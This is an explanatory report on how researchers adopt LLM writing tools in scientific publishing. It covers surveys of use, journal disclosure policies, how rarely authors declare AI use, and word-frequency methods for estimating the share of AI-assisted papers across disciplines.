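# Adoption of generative AI writing tools in scientific publishing and its effects on research communication across disciplines

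## How language models entered the writing of research papers

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate and revise text. Researchers began using them in large numbers to translate, correct and sometimes draft papers after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) tracked the words in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and found a sharper change in vocabulary after ChatGPT's release than the COVID-19 pandemic had caused.

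### From manuscript to journal

Authors submit a manuscript to a journal, where an editor decides whether it deserves a closer look. If it does, the editor sends it for peer review, in which researchers in the same field judge the work and usually ask for changes. Publication can take months, in some cases years, after submission, according to *Enabling preprint discovery, evaluation, and analysis with Europe PMC*, and after a rejection the authors have to spend more time preparing the paper for another journal. In computer science, conferences do much of what journals do elsewhere. Reviewers choose the papers and the conference publishes them.

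Many authors now upload the complete manuscript to a public server before it has gone through a journal's peer review. Such a paper is called a preprint. Physicists have posted preprints for decades, mostly on a server called arXiv. *Staying ahead of the curve* recounts that biologists followed in earnest after the server bioRxiv opened in 2013. Preprint servers check submissions only lightly. Physics Today (2026) reports that some 300 volunteer experts look over submissions to arXiv, and that one of them, the astrophysicist Ralph Wijers, used to spend about 30 seconds on each paper.

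Preprints can show a change in writing sooner than journal articles because they are published faster. A preprint from early 2024 reflects how its authors were writing a few weeks before, whereas a journal article from the same time may have been drafted before ChatGPT was released. Kobak and colleagues give publication speed as one reason why computational fields, which publish quickly, could show signs of LLM use earlier than clinical ones.

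### The parts of a paper

Papers in most fields open with an abstract, a summary of about a paragraph, which databases usually show for free even when the paper itself is behind a paywall. In the experimental sciences, four sections follow, known by their initials as IMRaD: introduction, methods, results and discussion. *Getting your message through* advises medical authors to move in the introduction from what researchers already know to what they do not, and to end with the aim of the study. The methods section describes how the authors planned and carried out the work, the results section gives the findings, and the discussion interprets them. *Dos and don’ts of a successfully peer-reviewed publication* dates the methods section to the 1850s and the fixed four-part scheme to the 1980s.

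The standard structure of a research paper is less widely used than its reputation suggests. Thelwall (2019, *The Rhetorical Structure of Science?*) counted the section headings in over a million articles from 22 broad disciplines and found none that was close to universal in any discipline. 86% of physics and astronomy articles had a section headed "Introduction", compared with 8% of history articles, although some of the others will have opened with an introduction that had no heading.

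Mathematics departs from the scheme because a theorem needs a proof, and there are no participants or instruments to describe. In Thelwall's count, 9% of mathematics and statistics articles had a section called "Methods" and 9% had one called "Results", though the sample was small (523 articles) and came from an archive built for biomedicine. Kuteeva and McGrath (2015), in *The theoretical research article as a reflection of disciplinary practices*, closely read 22 pure mathematics articles and interviewed their authors. They found two lines of argument in each text, the mathematics itself and a commentary on it, and traced this to the way mathematicians do research. Humanities journals have no recommended structure, according to University Affairs' *How to craft an organizational structure for your research article*, and the historians in Thelwall's data mostly wrote essays with few headings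 or none.

Comparing disciplines requires a part of the paper that they all share. Abstracts come closest, which is one reason studies of LLM use so often rely on them. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues analyzed introductions as well as abstracts, because the introduction was the body section that appeared most consistently across fields.

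### Why English, and at what cost

Scientists of the fifteenth to seventeenth centuries wrote to foreign colleagues in Latin. By the early twentieth century, English, French and German had roughly equal shares of international science, and English became dominant only in the 1970s. *Bioinformatics in Español* attributes this partly to the post-war growth of universities and journals that worked in English, and partly to the wish for a common scientific vocabulary.

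Pressure to publish in English is still growing, and translation software has added to it. Since 11 February 2026, arXiv has accepted papers in other languages only with a full English translation. Papers in other languages made up about 1% of submissions, Physics Today reports, and much of the online protest against the rule came from French mathematicians. arXiv's administrators replied that moderators cannot judge a paper they cannot read. They had discussed the rule for several years and adopted it because submissions had grown and free translation software had become good enough for the purpose.

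Kourilova-Urbanczik (2012), in *Some linguistic and pragmatic considerations affecting science reporting in English*, estimates that authors who learned English as a second language write about half of the articles in English-language peer-reviewed journals. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities in 2021. Among those who had published a single paper in English, scientists from Bolivia, Spain and Ukraine took a median of 51% longer than native speakers to write one, and scientists from Bangladesh, Japan and Nepal took 30% longer. More than a third of each group had had a paper rejected because of its English, compared with 14% of native speakers. About 43% of the non-native speakers were often asked by reviewers or editors to improve the language during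 revision, compared with 3% of native speakers.

These are the respondents' own recollections, from one cluster of fields. The gap in writing time disappeared among experienced authors, but Amano and colleagues suspect that this is partly survivorship bias, because people who still found English a burden may have left research before the survey.

Grammar is only one difficulty of writing papers in a second language. Kourilova-Urbanczik lists difficulties with organising a text, linking sentences, disagreeing politely, and modality, the choice between "shows", "suggests" and "may". *Science over language* cites evidence that reviewers and editors tend to rate a study's science as weaker when its English falls short of native fluency.

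Before 2022, getting help with writing papers depended heavily on money and connections. In the survey by Amano and colleagues, Japanese authors tended to pay professional editors, while Bolivians, Spaniards and Ukrainians tended to ask someone for a favour. Bangladeshi and Nepali authors did neither for most of their papers. Researchers in all eight countries surveyed made relatively little use of machine translation services such as Google Translate and DeepL. Grammar checkers such as Grammarly caught errors and suggested rewordings, mostly one sentence at a time, but could not suggest a better order for paragraphs.

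### What a language model does for an author

An LLM is a statistical model of text, trained on a very large body of writing to predict which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next in a passage. It writes by predicting a word or fragment, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Further training makes it follow instructions, so when an author pastes in a clumsy paragraph and asks for an improvement, the most likely continuation is a smoother version of the same paragraph.

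An LLM can translate a draft from Portuguese, polish existing English, cut an abstract from 400 words to the 250 a journal allows, or turn a page of notes into prose. These jobs used to need different tools or different people. The appeal is obvious for a researcher in Dhaka or Kathmandu with no budget for an editor, and Amano and colleagues were already urging journals and universities to allow AI tools for proofreading in July 2023. In this report, an assisted paper is one in which an LLM wrote or revised at least some of the text. Studies differ in how much of this use they try to count, and Liang and colleagues exclude simple corrections of spelling and grammar.

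An LLM produces likely continuations of a text, and these may not be true. When an author asks one for supporting literature, it may supply references to papers that do not exist. Many authors also use the same few models, each of which tends to use certain words, so words such as "delves" and "underscores" became much more common in abstracts once the models became available.

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 serves as a dividing line. Researchers who estimate LLM use treat text from before that date as human writing and compare later text with it. Kobak and colleagues, for example, project word frequencies forward from 2021 and 2022. Later releases don't provide as clear a dividing line. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, and Anthropic and Google opened the rival chatbots Claude and Bard (now Gemini). Word counts of this kind cannot separate the influence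 of one model from that of another.

The first official responses were bans. The 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main venues in the field that produced LLMs, barred LLM-written text unless it was part of an experiment, and the journal *Science* prohibited LLM-generated text, images and graphics. arXiv, by contrast, permits authors to use AI as a tool, but in 2026 it made clear that anyone who submits unchecked LLM output risks a year's suspension. According to CERN Courier (2026), the evidence it acts on includes invented references and leftover chatbot text addressed to the user, such as a reminder to replace placeholder figures with the experiment's actual data.

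On 1 October 2026, arXiv tightened its limit on how many papers each person may submit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the figures behind the decision. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363. Boboris names AI tools as one of the causes. Submissions still rose in October, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

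### Where researchers look for the evidence

Nobody can search the whole literature, so studies of LLM use rely on a few large collections. The US National Library of Medicine runs two of them, PubMed for abstracts and PubMed Central for full text. Others include SSRN, which began as a network for sharing social science working papers, and Dimensions, a commercial database from the company Digital Science.

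| Collection | What it holds | Disciplines it covers well | Thin or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Citations and abstracts | Biomedicine and health | Physics, mathematics, most social science, the humanities |
| PubMed Central | Full text, 11.3 million articles in 2025 | Biomedicine and the life sciences | Much the same as PubMed |
| arXiv | Over 3 million preprints | Physics, mathematics, computer science, statistics, electrical engineering | Laboratory biology, medicine, the humanities |
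| bioRxiv | Preprints | Biology | Clinical research, which goes to its sister server medRxiv |
| SSRN | Preprints and working papers | Economics, finance, law | Most of the natural sciences |
| Dimensions | Records of publications of many kinds | Nearly all, at least in part | Books and work in languages other than English |

PubMed covers parts of the behavioural sciences, chemical sciences and bioengineering, according to the University of Vermont library's guide. Figures for "chemistry" or "computation" in a study of PubMed may therefore cover only the biomedically relevant part of those fields.

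A large collection of papers can still represent disciplines very unevenly. Thelwall's sample from PubMed Central contained 345,324 articles in clinical medicine, 1,673 in history and six in the visual and performing arts. Its articles from outside medicine were not always typical of their fields either. More than half of those in philosophy and theology had a section headed "Conclusion", about the same share as in public health, probably because the philosophy in a medical archive is largely medical ethics. Readers can therefore learn little about philosophers in general from the sample's figures for philosophy.

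One question is how well such material can show how widely LLM use has spread in each discipline. Another is whether measures computed from the text of papers are still comparable across disciplines. Researchers have long compared fields and decades using readability scores, which typically combine sentence length with word length or rarity. If LLMs now rewrite a large share of the abstracts in one discipline and very few in another, the same score may not mean the same thing in both.

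## What counts as using a language model to write a paper

Estimates of the share of papers that involve an LLM run from 0.1% to 89%. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023, about 0.1%, included a statement that AI had been used for writing. *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimated that 89% of biomedical papers from December 2025 had wording that points to an LLM. The periods and fields differ, but the main reason for the gap is that the first study counted only disclosed use, while the second inferred use from word choice.

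### Four notions of use

Reported use is what researchers say in surveys about their own use of LLMs. It counts people, often including anyone who has ever used an LLM, and it depends heavily on the question asked. The same researcher may say no when asked about using AI to write a paper but yes when asked about using it to edit one.

Traceable use is use that changes the wording of a text enough for a statistical method to detect it. The usual method is to count marker words, which are style words such as "delve" or "underscore" that LLMs use more often than human authors did before 2023. It works only on groups of papers. Many people wrote "underscore" before ChatGPT, so a single occurrence is almost no evidence about one author, but a sharp rise across thousands of papers needs an explanation. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model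 assistance*, measure the share of papers whose prose fits the pattern of known assisted papers better than that of unassisted ones. They stress that this is a weaker claim than saying a machine wrote the paper, and they do not publish scores for individual papers.

Text counts as mostly generated when an LLM composed most of its sentences from something much shorter, such as a prompt, an outline or a table of results. Many people picture this when they hear that AI "wrote" a paper, but it is very hard to measure because word counts pick up both polishing and drafting. He and Bu say they cannot separate language polishing, which most journals allow, from generation that might break the rules. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, has the same difficulty and suspects that most use is innocuous polishing or translation.

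Declared use is LLM use that an author reports in the paper itself. Saad and Ting, for example, state that they drafted and revised the text themselves, then used Claude Opus 5 to edit the prose and grammar throughout. Gray states that he used no LLM tools at any stage. A declaration is the most certain evidence of LLM use, but very few authors make one.

Readers mostly want to know what share of papers were written with help from a language model. Surveys, traces of model use and declarations are all indirect evidence about that share. It includes papers that were mostly generated, but nobody knows what proportion they make up.

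### People, papers and sentences

The share of researchers who use LLMs can't be treated as the share of papers written with them. Suppose that any given researcher has a 28% chance of running a manuscript through an LLM. If each paper has two authors who decide independently, 48% of papers will be assisted, because either author is enough. The share of researchers can also overstate the share of papers, since a survey about past use counts a researcher who polished one abstract with an LLM in 2023 and never used one again.

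Shares of sentences can also mislead because the same share can correspond to very different shares of papers. If authors use an LLM to revise a fifth of the sentences in 40 of 100 equally long papers, 40% of the papers are assisted but only 8% of the sentences are. If they instead generate eight of the papers in full, both shares are 8%. Liang and colleagues estimate a share of sentences, while Saad and Ting estimate a share of papers, so a difference between their percentages may not be a disagreement.

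This problem affects He and Bu's best-known result, that in early 2025 one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical evidence of it. They got the 40 by dividing an estimate of about 17% by a disclosure rate of 0.43%. To get the estimate, they treated all the adjectives in a group of abstracts as a mix of human and LLM writing and calculated the proportions, so the 17% is closer to a share of text than a share of papers. If authors typically use an LLM to revise only part of an abstract, more than 17% of abstracts are assisted, and the true ratio is higher than 40.

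Even when studies all measure the share of texts that used an LLM, their estimates depend on the length of those texts. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 54% of complete methods sections from December 2025 had a trace of LLM use, compared with 32% of random 255-word passages from the same sections. A longer text gives an author more chances to use an LLM, and more chances for a marker word to appear when they do.

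### Four hard cases

A physicist might write a paper in English and ask an LLM to correct the grammar of one section. She would report this in a survey that asked about editing, but not in one that asked about drafting. Saad and Ting's definition includes such a paper, but Liang and colleagues' does not. Correcting articles and verb endings adds no marker words to detect, but a request to "improve this section" may add several. The text is clearly not LLM-generated, and many journals would not ask her to declare the use.

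If a chemist writes a complete paper in Korean and has an LLM translate it, the LLM chooses every English word, so the text may show signs of LLM use as strong as those in a generated paper. But the paper is not mostly generated, because the chemist composed every sentence and the LLM worked from a text about as long as its output. Surveys that ask only about editing or drafting can miss this use. Journal rules are also unclear about translation, because it falls between stylistic copy-editing, which many publishers exempt from declaration, and text generation, which they do not.

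Papers that relied most on an LLM can show the least evidence of it in their published text. For example, a historian might give an LLM an outline, receive a full draft and rewrite it by hand until little of the generated wording is left. His paper is assisted, he would tick "first draft" in a survey, and most journals would expect him to declare it. Saad and Ting cannot detect a paper like this, so they describe their numbers as a lower bound.

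An author who has never used an LLM can also raise the count. Suppose she has read hundreds of recent abstracts and begun to write "underscore" where she used to write "show". She hasn't used an LLM under any definition based on her conduct, but her paper adds to the rise in marker words, and a method that compares today's word frequencies with a projection from pre-ChatGPT data will attribute that rise to LLM use. Saad and Ting list this spread of vocabulary among the limits of their work. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that people have begun to copy LLM vocabulary in speech, and other evidence that writers now avoid the best-known marker words. They don't know which effect is stronger, but they expect both to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing.

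| Case | Reported in a survey? | Trace in the text? | Mostly generated? | Declaration expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One section corrected for grammar | If the survey asks about editing | Faint or none | No | Often not |
| Whole paper translated from Korean | If it asks about translation | Strong | No | Depends on the publisher |
| Draft generated from an outline, then rewritten by hand | If it asks about drafting | Faint or none | The draft, but not the published text | Yes |
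| "Underscore" picked up from reading | No | Yes, though no LLM was involved | No | No |

### What researchers say in surveys

By the second half of 2023, about a fifth of researchers reported using LLMs on their manuscripts. Holzwarth and colleagues list three surveys from that year: 20% of 3,838 postdocs used them to refine text, 22% of 2,165 authors found through PubMed used them to write or edit manuscripts, and 21% of 1,659 recent authors used them to help write papers.

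Later surveys agree much less. In the largest on the list, which *Nature* published in May 2025, 28% of the 5,229 respondents had used AI to edit a paper and 8% to write a first draft. Gray adds that a further 30–40% said they would consider such uses. It is uncertain when the survey was conducted. Holzwarth and colleagues date it to March to May 2024, a year before publication, while Gray dates it to early 2025.

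*LLMs as Research Tools* (Liao, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) and *Is generative AI reshaping academic practices worldwide?* (Mohammadi, Thelwall and colleagues, 2026) report surveys of researchers about LLMs, conducted in the same months of early 2024. The publisher Wiley ran surveys in 2024 and 2025. The table uses the surveys' wording, shortened in places by Holzwarth and colleagues.

| Survey | When | Respondents | Use | Share |
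|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Nov 2023–Apr 2024 | 816 published authors | Fix grammar or rephrase | 50% |
| | | | Draft paragraphs from ideas | 21% |
| | | | Direct writing (overall) | 43% |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Jan–Mar 2024 | 2,021 publishing academics in 20 countries | Proofreading drafts | 17% |
| | | | Synthesizing drafts | 16% |
| | | | Translating text | 18% |
| Wiley | Mar–Apr 2024 | 1,043 researchers | Proofreading and editing | 38% |
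| | | | Help with translation | 40% |
| *Nature* | Mar–May 2024 or early 2025 | 5,229 researchers | To edit your paper | 28% |
| | | | To translate your paper | 8% |
| | | | To write the first draft | 8% |
| Wiley | Jul–Aug 2025 | 341–557 people in academia, healthcare and other sectors | Writing assistance (copyediting, translation, etc.) | Over 70% |

Liao and colleagues' 50% and Mohammadi and colleagues' 17% come from surveys done at almost the same time. The wording explains some of the difference, since "fix grammar or rephrase" covers more than proofreading. The sample probably explains more. Liao and colleagues emailed 107,346 authors with verified profiles on the paper search engine Semantic Scholar and got 816 usable responses, less than 1%. People who answer an unsolicited survey about LLMs are likely to be interested in them, and 40% of those who gave their field were computer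 scientists, so the 50% is more likely to be too high than too low for researchers in general.

How often respondents use an LLM matters as much as how the survey question is worded. In Liao and colleagues' survey, 43% of respondents had at some point used an LLM for direct writing, which covers drafting, shortening and changing the style of a text. According to Gray, 9% did so frequently or very frequently. Gray also gives lower figures for Mohammadi and colleagues' survey than Holzwarth and colleagues do, at 13% for proofreading and 12.5% for initial drafting. Both are a little over three-quarters of the corresponding figure in the table, which suggests that the two sources used different denominators.

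The Wiley figure of over 70% needs the most care, because Holzwarth and colleagues cite it as agreeing well with their own high estimates. Wiley's press release, *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025), reports that 62% of the 2,430 researchers Wiley surveyed in August 2025 used AI for research and publication tasks, up from 45% a year earlier. It is hard to see how more than 70% of the same people could have used it for writing assistance, which is only one of those tasks. Holzwarth and colleagues give a sample of only 341 to 557 for that question, so the 70% almost certainly describes a subgroup. If the subgroup is people who already use AI for research and publication, a little over 43% of all respondents would have used it for writing assistance.

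Surveys give only a rough picture of how AI use differs between disciplines. In Wiley's 2024 survey, computer scientists were among the most likely to use AI at work, as were researchers in China and Germany, according to infoDOCKET's *How are researchers using AI?* (2025). Mohammadi and colleagues found substantial differences between disciplines, and the highest adoption in some non-Western countries, possibly because researchers there need translation more. Liao and colleagues found wide use in every field, but computer scientists had fewer ethical concerns and were more comfortable telling others about their use.

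*Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) reports that 69% of the 1,017 researchers surveyed by Springer Nature and TBI Communications in 2025 used AI frequently or occasionally in research or publishing. Mathematicians were more likely than others to say they did not plan to use it. Humanities and social science researchers were keener on AI-assisted publishing than many scientists and engineers. The survey also asked whether people would submit to a journal built around AI, which Springer Nature has since launched, so its respondents may lean towards the technology.

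Self-selection raises survey figures for LLM use, and reluctance to admit use lowers them. Holzwarth and colleagues think people use LLMs more than they report in surveys, and add that a survey about specific tasks will miss use for other tasks. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### What journals ask for

In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, two bodies whose guidance many journals follow, ruled out AI as an author and asked researchers to declare their use of it. Most leading journals now have their own rule. He and Bu collected the policies of 5,114 journals from the top quarter of their fields by citations. In January 2025, 3,556 of them allowed AI and required disclosure, 1,529 had no policy on authors' use, 27 prohibited it, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800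 more required disclosure, bringing the share to about 85%.

*Science* moved the same way later in 2023, when its editors replaced their initial ban. He and Bu report that authors may now use AI for writing assistance if they clearly declare it.

Even the outright bans are ambiguous. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the 27, "does not consider papers generated using AI products" because every named author must be able to take full responsibility for the contents. This clearly excludes a mostly generated paper, but it is less clear whether it excludes one with a single AI-corrected section. At the other extreme, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions* does not ask for disclosure because its office cannot check for AI use consistently.

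Most journals that require disclosure want it in the methods, the acknowledgments or a separate statement before the references, and a few ask for it in the cover letter or the submission system. The *Journal of World Prehistory* asks authors to say which tool they used and how. By mid-2025, Gray writes, most publishers required authors to disclose text generation but not stylistic copy-editing, though some want every use disclosed. The publishers' association STM has proposed a classification of AI uses to make such distinctions clearer, and Wiley issued guidelines in October 2025 with worked examples of when and how to disclose, according to UKSG's *New Wiley guidelines for researchers on responsible AI use* (2025).

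The word "AI" can also refer to tools other than language models. A reader commenting on Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) said he has dictated his work through speech recognition software for years because of a disability. He pointed out that this software is a form of AI, and so is a spellchecker. He does not use ChatGPT and would resent being grouped with people who do.

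He and Bu found no significant difference in the monthly growth of their estimate of AI use between journals with and without an AI policy, either overall or within broad fields. This is weaker evidence that the policies failed than their title suggests. They did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and papers take months to publish, so recent policies may not have had time to work. Bans were too rare to test separately. A rule that allows AI and asks for disclosure isn't meant to reduce use, so its effect should show in the number of declarations.

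### How few authors declare

He and Bu found declarations of AI use in 0.01% of papers from the start of 2023 and 0.43% of papers from January to March 2025. Their sample contains only 4,513 papers from 2025, so the later figure is based on about twenty declarations at most. Two-thirds of the 76 declarations appeared in journals with an AI policy. About 70% of all the journals had one, so there is no sign that a policy makes authors more likely to declare AI use, although 76 papers are too few to settle the question.

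Gray searched Web of Science, a citation database, for papers that acknowledged an LLM. He found 1,551 among the roughly 2.6 million articles from 2024, or 0.06%. The database does not record every acknowledgment, so this is probably an undercount.

Saad and Ting have the best figures for a single field. They searched the full text of astronomy papers for sentences in which authors said they had used an LLM, and read every match to remove false ones. In 2025, 0.81% of papers had such a declaration. Using a model of marker-word counts, they estimate that 54% had a trace of LLM use, or about 66 papers for every one with a declaration. Nearly all the declarations were for grammar, clarity or language editing.

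Saad and Ting checked 150 papers without a detected declaration and found no missed declarations. With a sample of that size, the scan could still have missed declarations in up to about 2% of papers, which is more than twice the rate they found. If 2.8% of papers really contained declarations, about one in 19 assisted papers would have declared its use, and the great majority would still be undeclared.

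Another commenter under the Times Higher Education article suggested that authors who didn't disclose AI use simply hadn't used it. That may be true of any particular paper, and He and Bu acknowledge that formulaic technical prose and the habits of non-native English speakers can produce false positives. But it is much harder to believe of the literature as a whole. In the full texts they analyzed, the average paper had about 15 words from their list of AI-associated vocabulary between 2020 and 2022, and more than 30 by 2025.

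Researchers report disclosing their AI use far more often than their papers show. In the Springer Nature survey, an average of 39% said they always disclosed it, and a third never had. Among medical researchers, 70% always disclosed and 9% never did. In science, technology, engineering and mathematics, 34% always disclosed. Gray reports that *Nature*'s respondents left about half of their use undisclosed. If the respondents to either survey were typical of authors in general, a large share of recent papers would contain declarations, but fewer than one in a hundred do. Some respondents may have told the editor privately, some may have been thinking only of drafting when they answered, and others probably gave the answer that sounded responsible.

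### Why authors stay silent

Some authors don't declare that they used an LLM because they don't have to, for example if they used it only for grammar and their publisher exempts copy-editing. He and Bu also point out that many authors don't know the new rules well and that the rules don't make clear how much use requires a statement.

Saad and Ting favor stigma as the explanation. The declarations they read are for help that journals already permit, and they conclude that the majority who declare nothing are avoiding embarrassment rather than hiding misconduct. He and Bu write that authors may expect editors and reviewers to doubt their originality, examine the paper more harshly or think less of them. They cite research that found that people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI.

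Saad and Ting infer the behaviour of authors who did not declare LLM use from that of authors who did, which weakens their argument. Authors who generated whole sections have much more to lose by declaring it than those who used an LLM only for grammar, so they would be missing from the declarations whether they were few or many.

Gray finds some evidence that this is happening. *How is ChatGPT acknowledged in academic publications?* (Kousha, 2024) examined 1,759 publications that acknowledged ChatGPT. About 80% of the acknowledgments were for editing and proofreading and 3.5% for drafting sections, a ratio of about 23 to one. In *Nature*'s survey, 28% of researchers had edited a paper with AI and 8% had written a first draft with it, a ratio of 3.5 to one. The comparison is rough, because one set of figures counts papers and the other counts people, and someone who has drafted with an LLM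 may have done it only once. But if authors followed the disclosure rules, the ratio of editing to drafting should be lower in acknowledgments than in the survey, because copy-editing is the use that publishers most often exempt.

In *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, telescoper (2026), an editor of the *Open Journal of Astrophysics*, says that in his experience authors who declare LLM use understate how much they relied on it. This is one editor's impression, from a journal that has had a flood of poor submissions.

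The decline of "delve" is harder to interpret. In March and April 2024, several studies publicised the word as a sign of ChatGPT. Authors soon began to use it less, while less famous marker words kept spreading. Gray suggests that authors may have learned that "delve" was bad style, or may have been hiding their use of an LLM. He favours the second explanation, arguing that an author who only wanted better prose would be willing to declare the LLM, and few do. But such an author would also have deleted "delve" and declared nothing if they believed that copy-editing was exempt from disclosure, so the word's decline doesn't show which explanation is right.

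Early-career researchers are the least likely to disclose. In *Nature*'s survey, PhD students and other early-career researchers did not disclose more than three-quarters of their use. In Springer Nature's survey, 47% of senior academics always disclosed, compared with an average of 39%. Stigma could explain this, since a student has more to fear from a suspicious reviewer than a professor does, but ignorance of the rules could explain it about as well.

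Most undisclosed use is probably editing, because editing is more common than drafting and authors often don't have to declare it. Some evidence suggests that some authors hide drafting, but nobody has measured how many. Gray proposes that journals require every paper to include a statement about LLM use, including copy-editing, even if the authors used none. Some authors would lie, but he expects that many who now say nothing would be unwilling to publish a false statement.

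## How the share of assisted papers is estimated

Fewer than one paper in a hundred declares LLM use, so researchers estimate the share of assisted papers from the papers' wording. Estimates for 2024 range from 12% to 52%. Much of this spread arises because every method has to supply values for two quantities that nobody can observe.

### Checking papers one by one

Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026), in *Beyond Via*, went back to counting words because classifiers, programs that label a document as human or LLM text, produced too many false positives. The team had trained several classifiers on real abstracts from 2022 and on versions rewritten by models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic. The classifiers mislabeled real abstracts as LLM text about 20% of the time or more. At that rate, counting the positives in a set of 10,000 abstracts that no LLM had touched would give 2,000 assisted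 abstracts.

Liang and colleagues cite evidence that detectors can mistake the writing of language learners for LLM text. If researchers subtracted the same false-positive rate everywhere, a correction that suits British papers would probably be too small for Korean ones.

Commercial detectors also disagree. Holzwarth and colleagues report that two products gave estimates of 7% and 4% for the same set of 2023 preprints on language processing. They left out a third because it reported high LLM use in papers from before 2022.

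### One equation with two unknowns

Counting words across thousands of papers avoids a verdict on any single one. Take one marker word. Let q be the share of papers that contain it today, and p the share that would contain it if nobody used an LLM, which is the word's baseline. Let m be the share of assisted papers that contain it, and β the prevalence. Today's papers are a mix of assisted and unassisted ones, so

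q = (1 − β)p + βm

which rearranges to

β = (q − p) / (m − p)

Researchers can count q almost exactly, but they have not been able to observe p since ChatGPT came out. They cannot count m either, because they don't know which papers are assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues use this equation to derive their own estimator, but it also helps in comparing the other estimators, which differ mainly in what they substitute for p and m.

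### The frequency gap

Kobak and colleagues report the difference q − p, also called the excess or frequency gap (their paper swaps the two letters). Since m − p can't be larger than 1, dividing by it could only raise the result, so the gap is a lower bound on prevalence. In 2024, the share of PubMed abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points above its baseline. If LLMs caused the whole rise, they were used on at least 5.2% of abstracts.

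For the baseline, Kobak and colleagues extended the change in each word's share of abstracts between 2021 and 2022 for two more years, counting any fall as no change. A word that rose from 4% of abstracts in 2021 to 5% in 2022 would have an expected share of 7% in 2024.

Counting a single word misses most assisted abstracts, so they also counted abstracts with at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rare style words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a set of ten common ones, including "across", "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. Their main estimate, the average of the two, is that LLMs processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. The two sets have no words in common, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of vocabulary.

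Ordinary changes in language are a poor explanation for a gap this large. From 2013 to 2019, no word had a gap of more than one point. Many did during the pandemic, but almost all of them were subject words such as "remdesivir", while those in 2024 were almost all style words. The four most common COVID terms together had a gap of 6.9 points in 2021, about half the 2024 figure.

The frequency gap underestimates the true share by an amount nobody can determine. An assisted abstract adds to the gap only if it contains a marker word that it would otherwise have lacked. So the gap misses assisted abstracts whose authors deleted the marker words and those that would have included one anyway.

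Gray applied a variant of this method to the full text of articles in Dimensions. For each group of words, he took the largest yearly growth between 2016 and 2022 and assumed the same growth for 2023 and 2024. This sets a high baseline, which makes the estimate cautious. He counted only papers with at least two of eight marker words, and found about 731,000 more of them in 2024 than expected, or 12% of all articles. As a check, he ran the same calculation on "red", "blue" and "yellow", which LLMs are not expected to overuse, and got an excess of 0.6%.

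### The mixture model

Liang and colleagues estimated the LLM side of the equation from text they generated. They took paragraphs written before ChatGPT, had an LLM reduce each one to an outline, and then had it write a full paragraph from the outline. They used outlines because an LLM given only a paper's title would have invented findings and written unrealistic prose. The resulting human and LLM samples have nearly the same content.

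For every word in the vocabulary, they count the share of human sentences and the share of LLM sentences that contain it. From these shares they can calculate how probable any sentence X is under each kind of writing. For human writing, P(X), they multiply together the human share for every word the sentence contains, and one minus the share for every word it lacks. M(X) is the same product with the LLM shares. They then treat a body of text as a mixture:

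D(X) = (1 − α)P(X) + αM(X)

The estimate is the value of α that makes the observed sentences most probable, found by maximising the sum of log[(1 − α)P(X) + αM(X)] over all sentences. The method uses the full vocabulary, so words that LLMs underuse count as evidence along with words they overuse.

The result, α, is a share of sentences. It reached 22.5% for computer science abstracts in September 2024, the highest of any group in the study. Liang and colleagues tested the method by mixing known amounts of LLM text, from 0% to 25%, into papers from 2022, and the estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. For November 2022, when α should have been close to zero, the method gave between 2.4% and 3.4% for the four groups they describe. They also report that the method overestimates the share when there is little LLM text and underestimates it when there is a lot. Running abstracts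 through an LLM for proofreading raised the estimate by about one point, so α mostly leaves out light corrections.

These tests use LLM text that the researchers generated, so they can't show whether it resembles what scientists get from their own prompts. In *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, Geng and Trotta (2024) made their LLM sample differently, by having GPT-3.5 revise 10,000 abstracts from 2022 with the prompt "Revise the following sentences". They measured how much the frequency of each word changed, then found the share of revised abstracts that best explained the changes in word frequency in real abstracts. They estimated that about 35% of computer science abstracts were in LLM style in early 2024, while Liang and colleagues estimated 18% for almost the same period.

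Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of prompts and models, and the equation shows how that can happen. A light revision keeps most of the author's words, so m stays close to p and it takes more assisted abstracts to account for the same rise. In Geng and Trotta's test, GPT-3.5 doubled the frequency of "significant" in computer science abstracts, from 0.09 to 0.18 uses per abstract. If the word's frequency in real abstracts had risen from 0.09 to 0.12, the rise of 0.03 would be a third of the 0.09 that GPT-3.5 added, so a third of abstracts would be assisted. If a heavier prompt had raised the frequency to 0.27 in the test, the same rise would imply that only a sixth were assisted.

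Prompts are probably only part of the explanation, because Geng and Trotta estimate the share of abstracts, while Liang and colleagues estimate the share of sentences, which is lower if authors have an LLM revise only part of an abstract. Geng and Trotta call their result "LLM impact" because authors who use an LLM for grammar, translation or polishing change word frequencies by different amounts.

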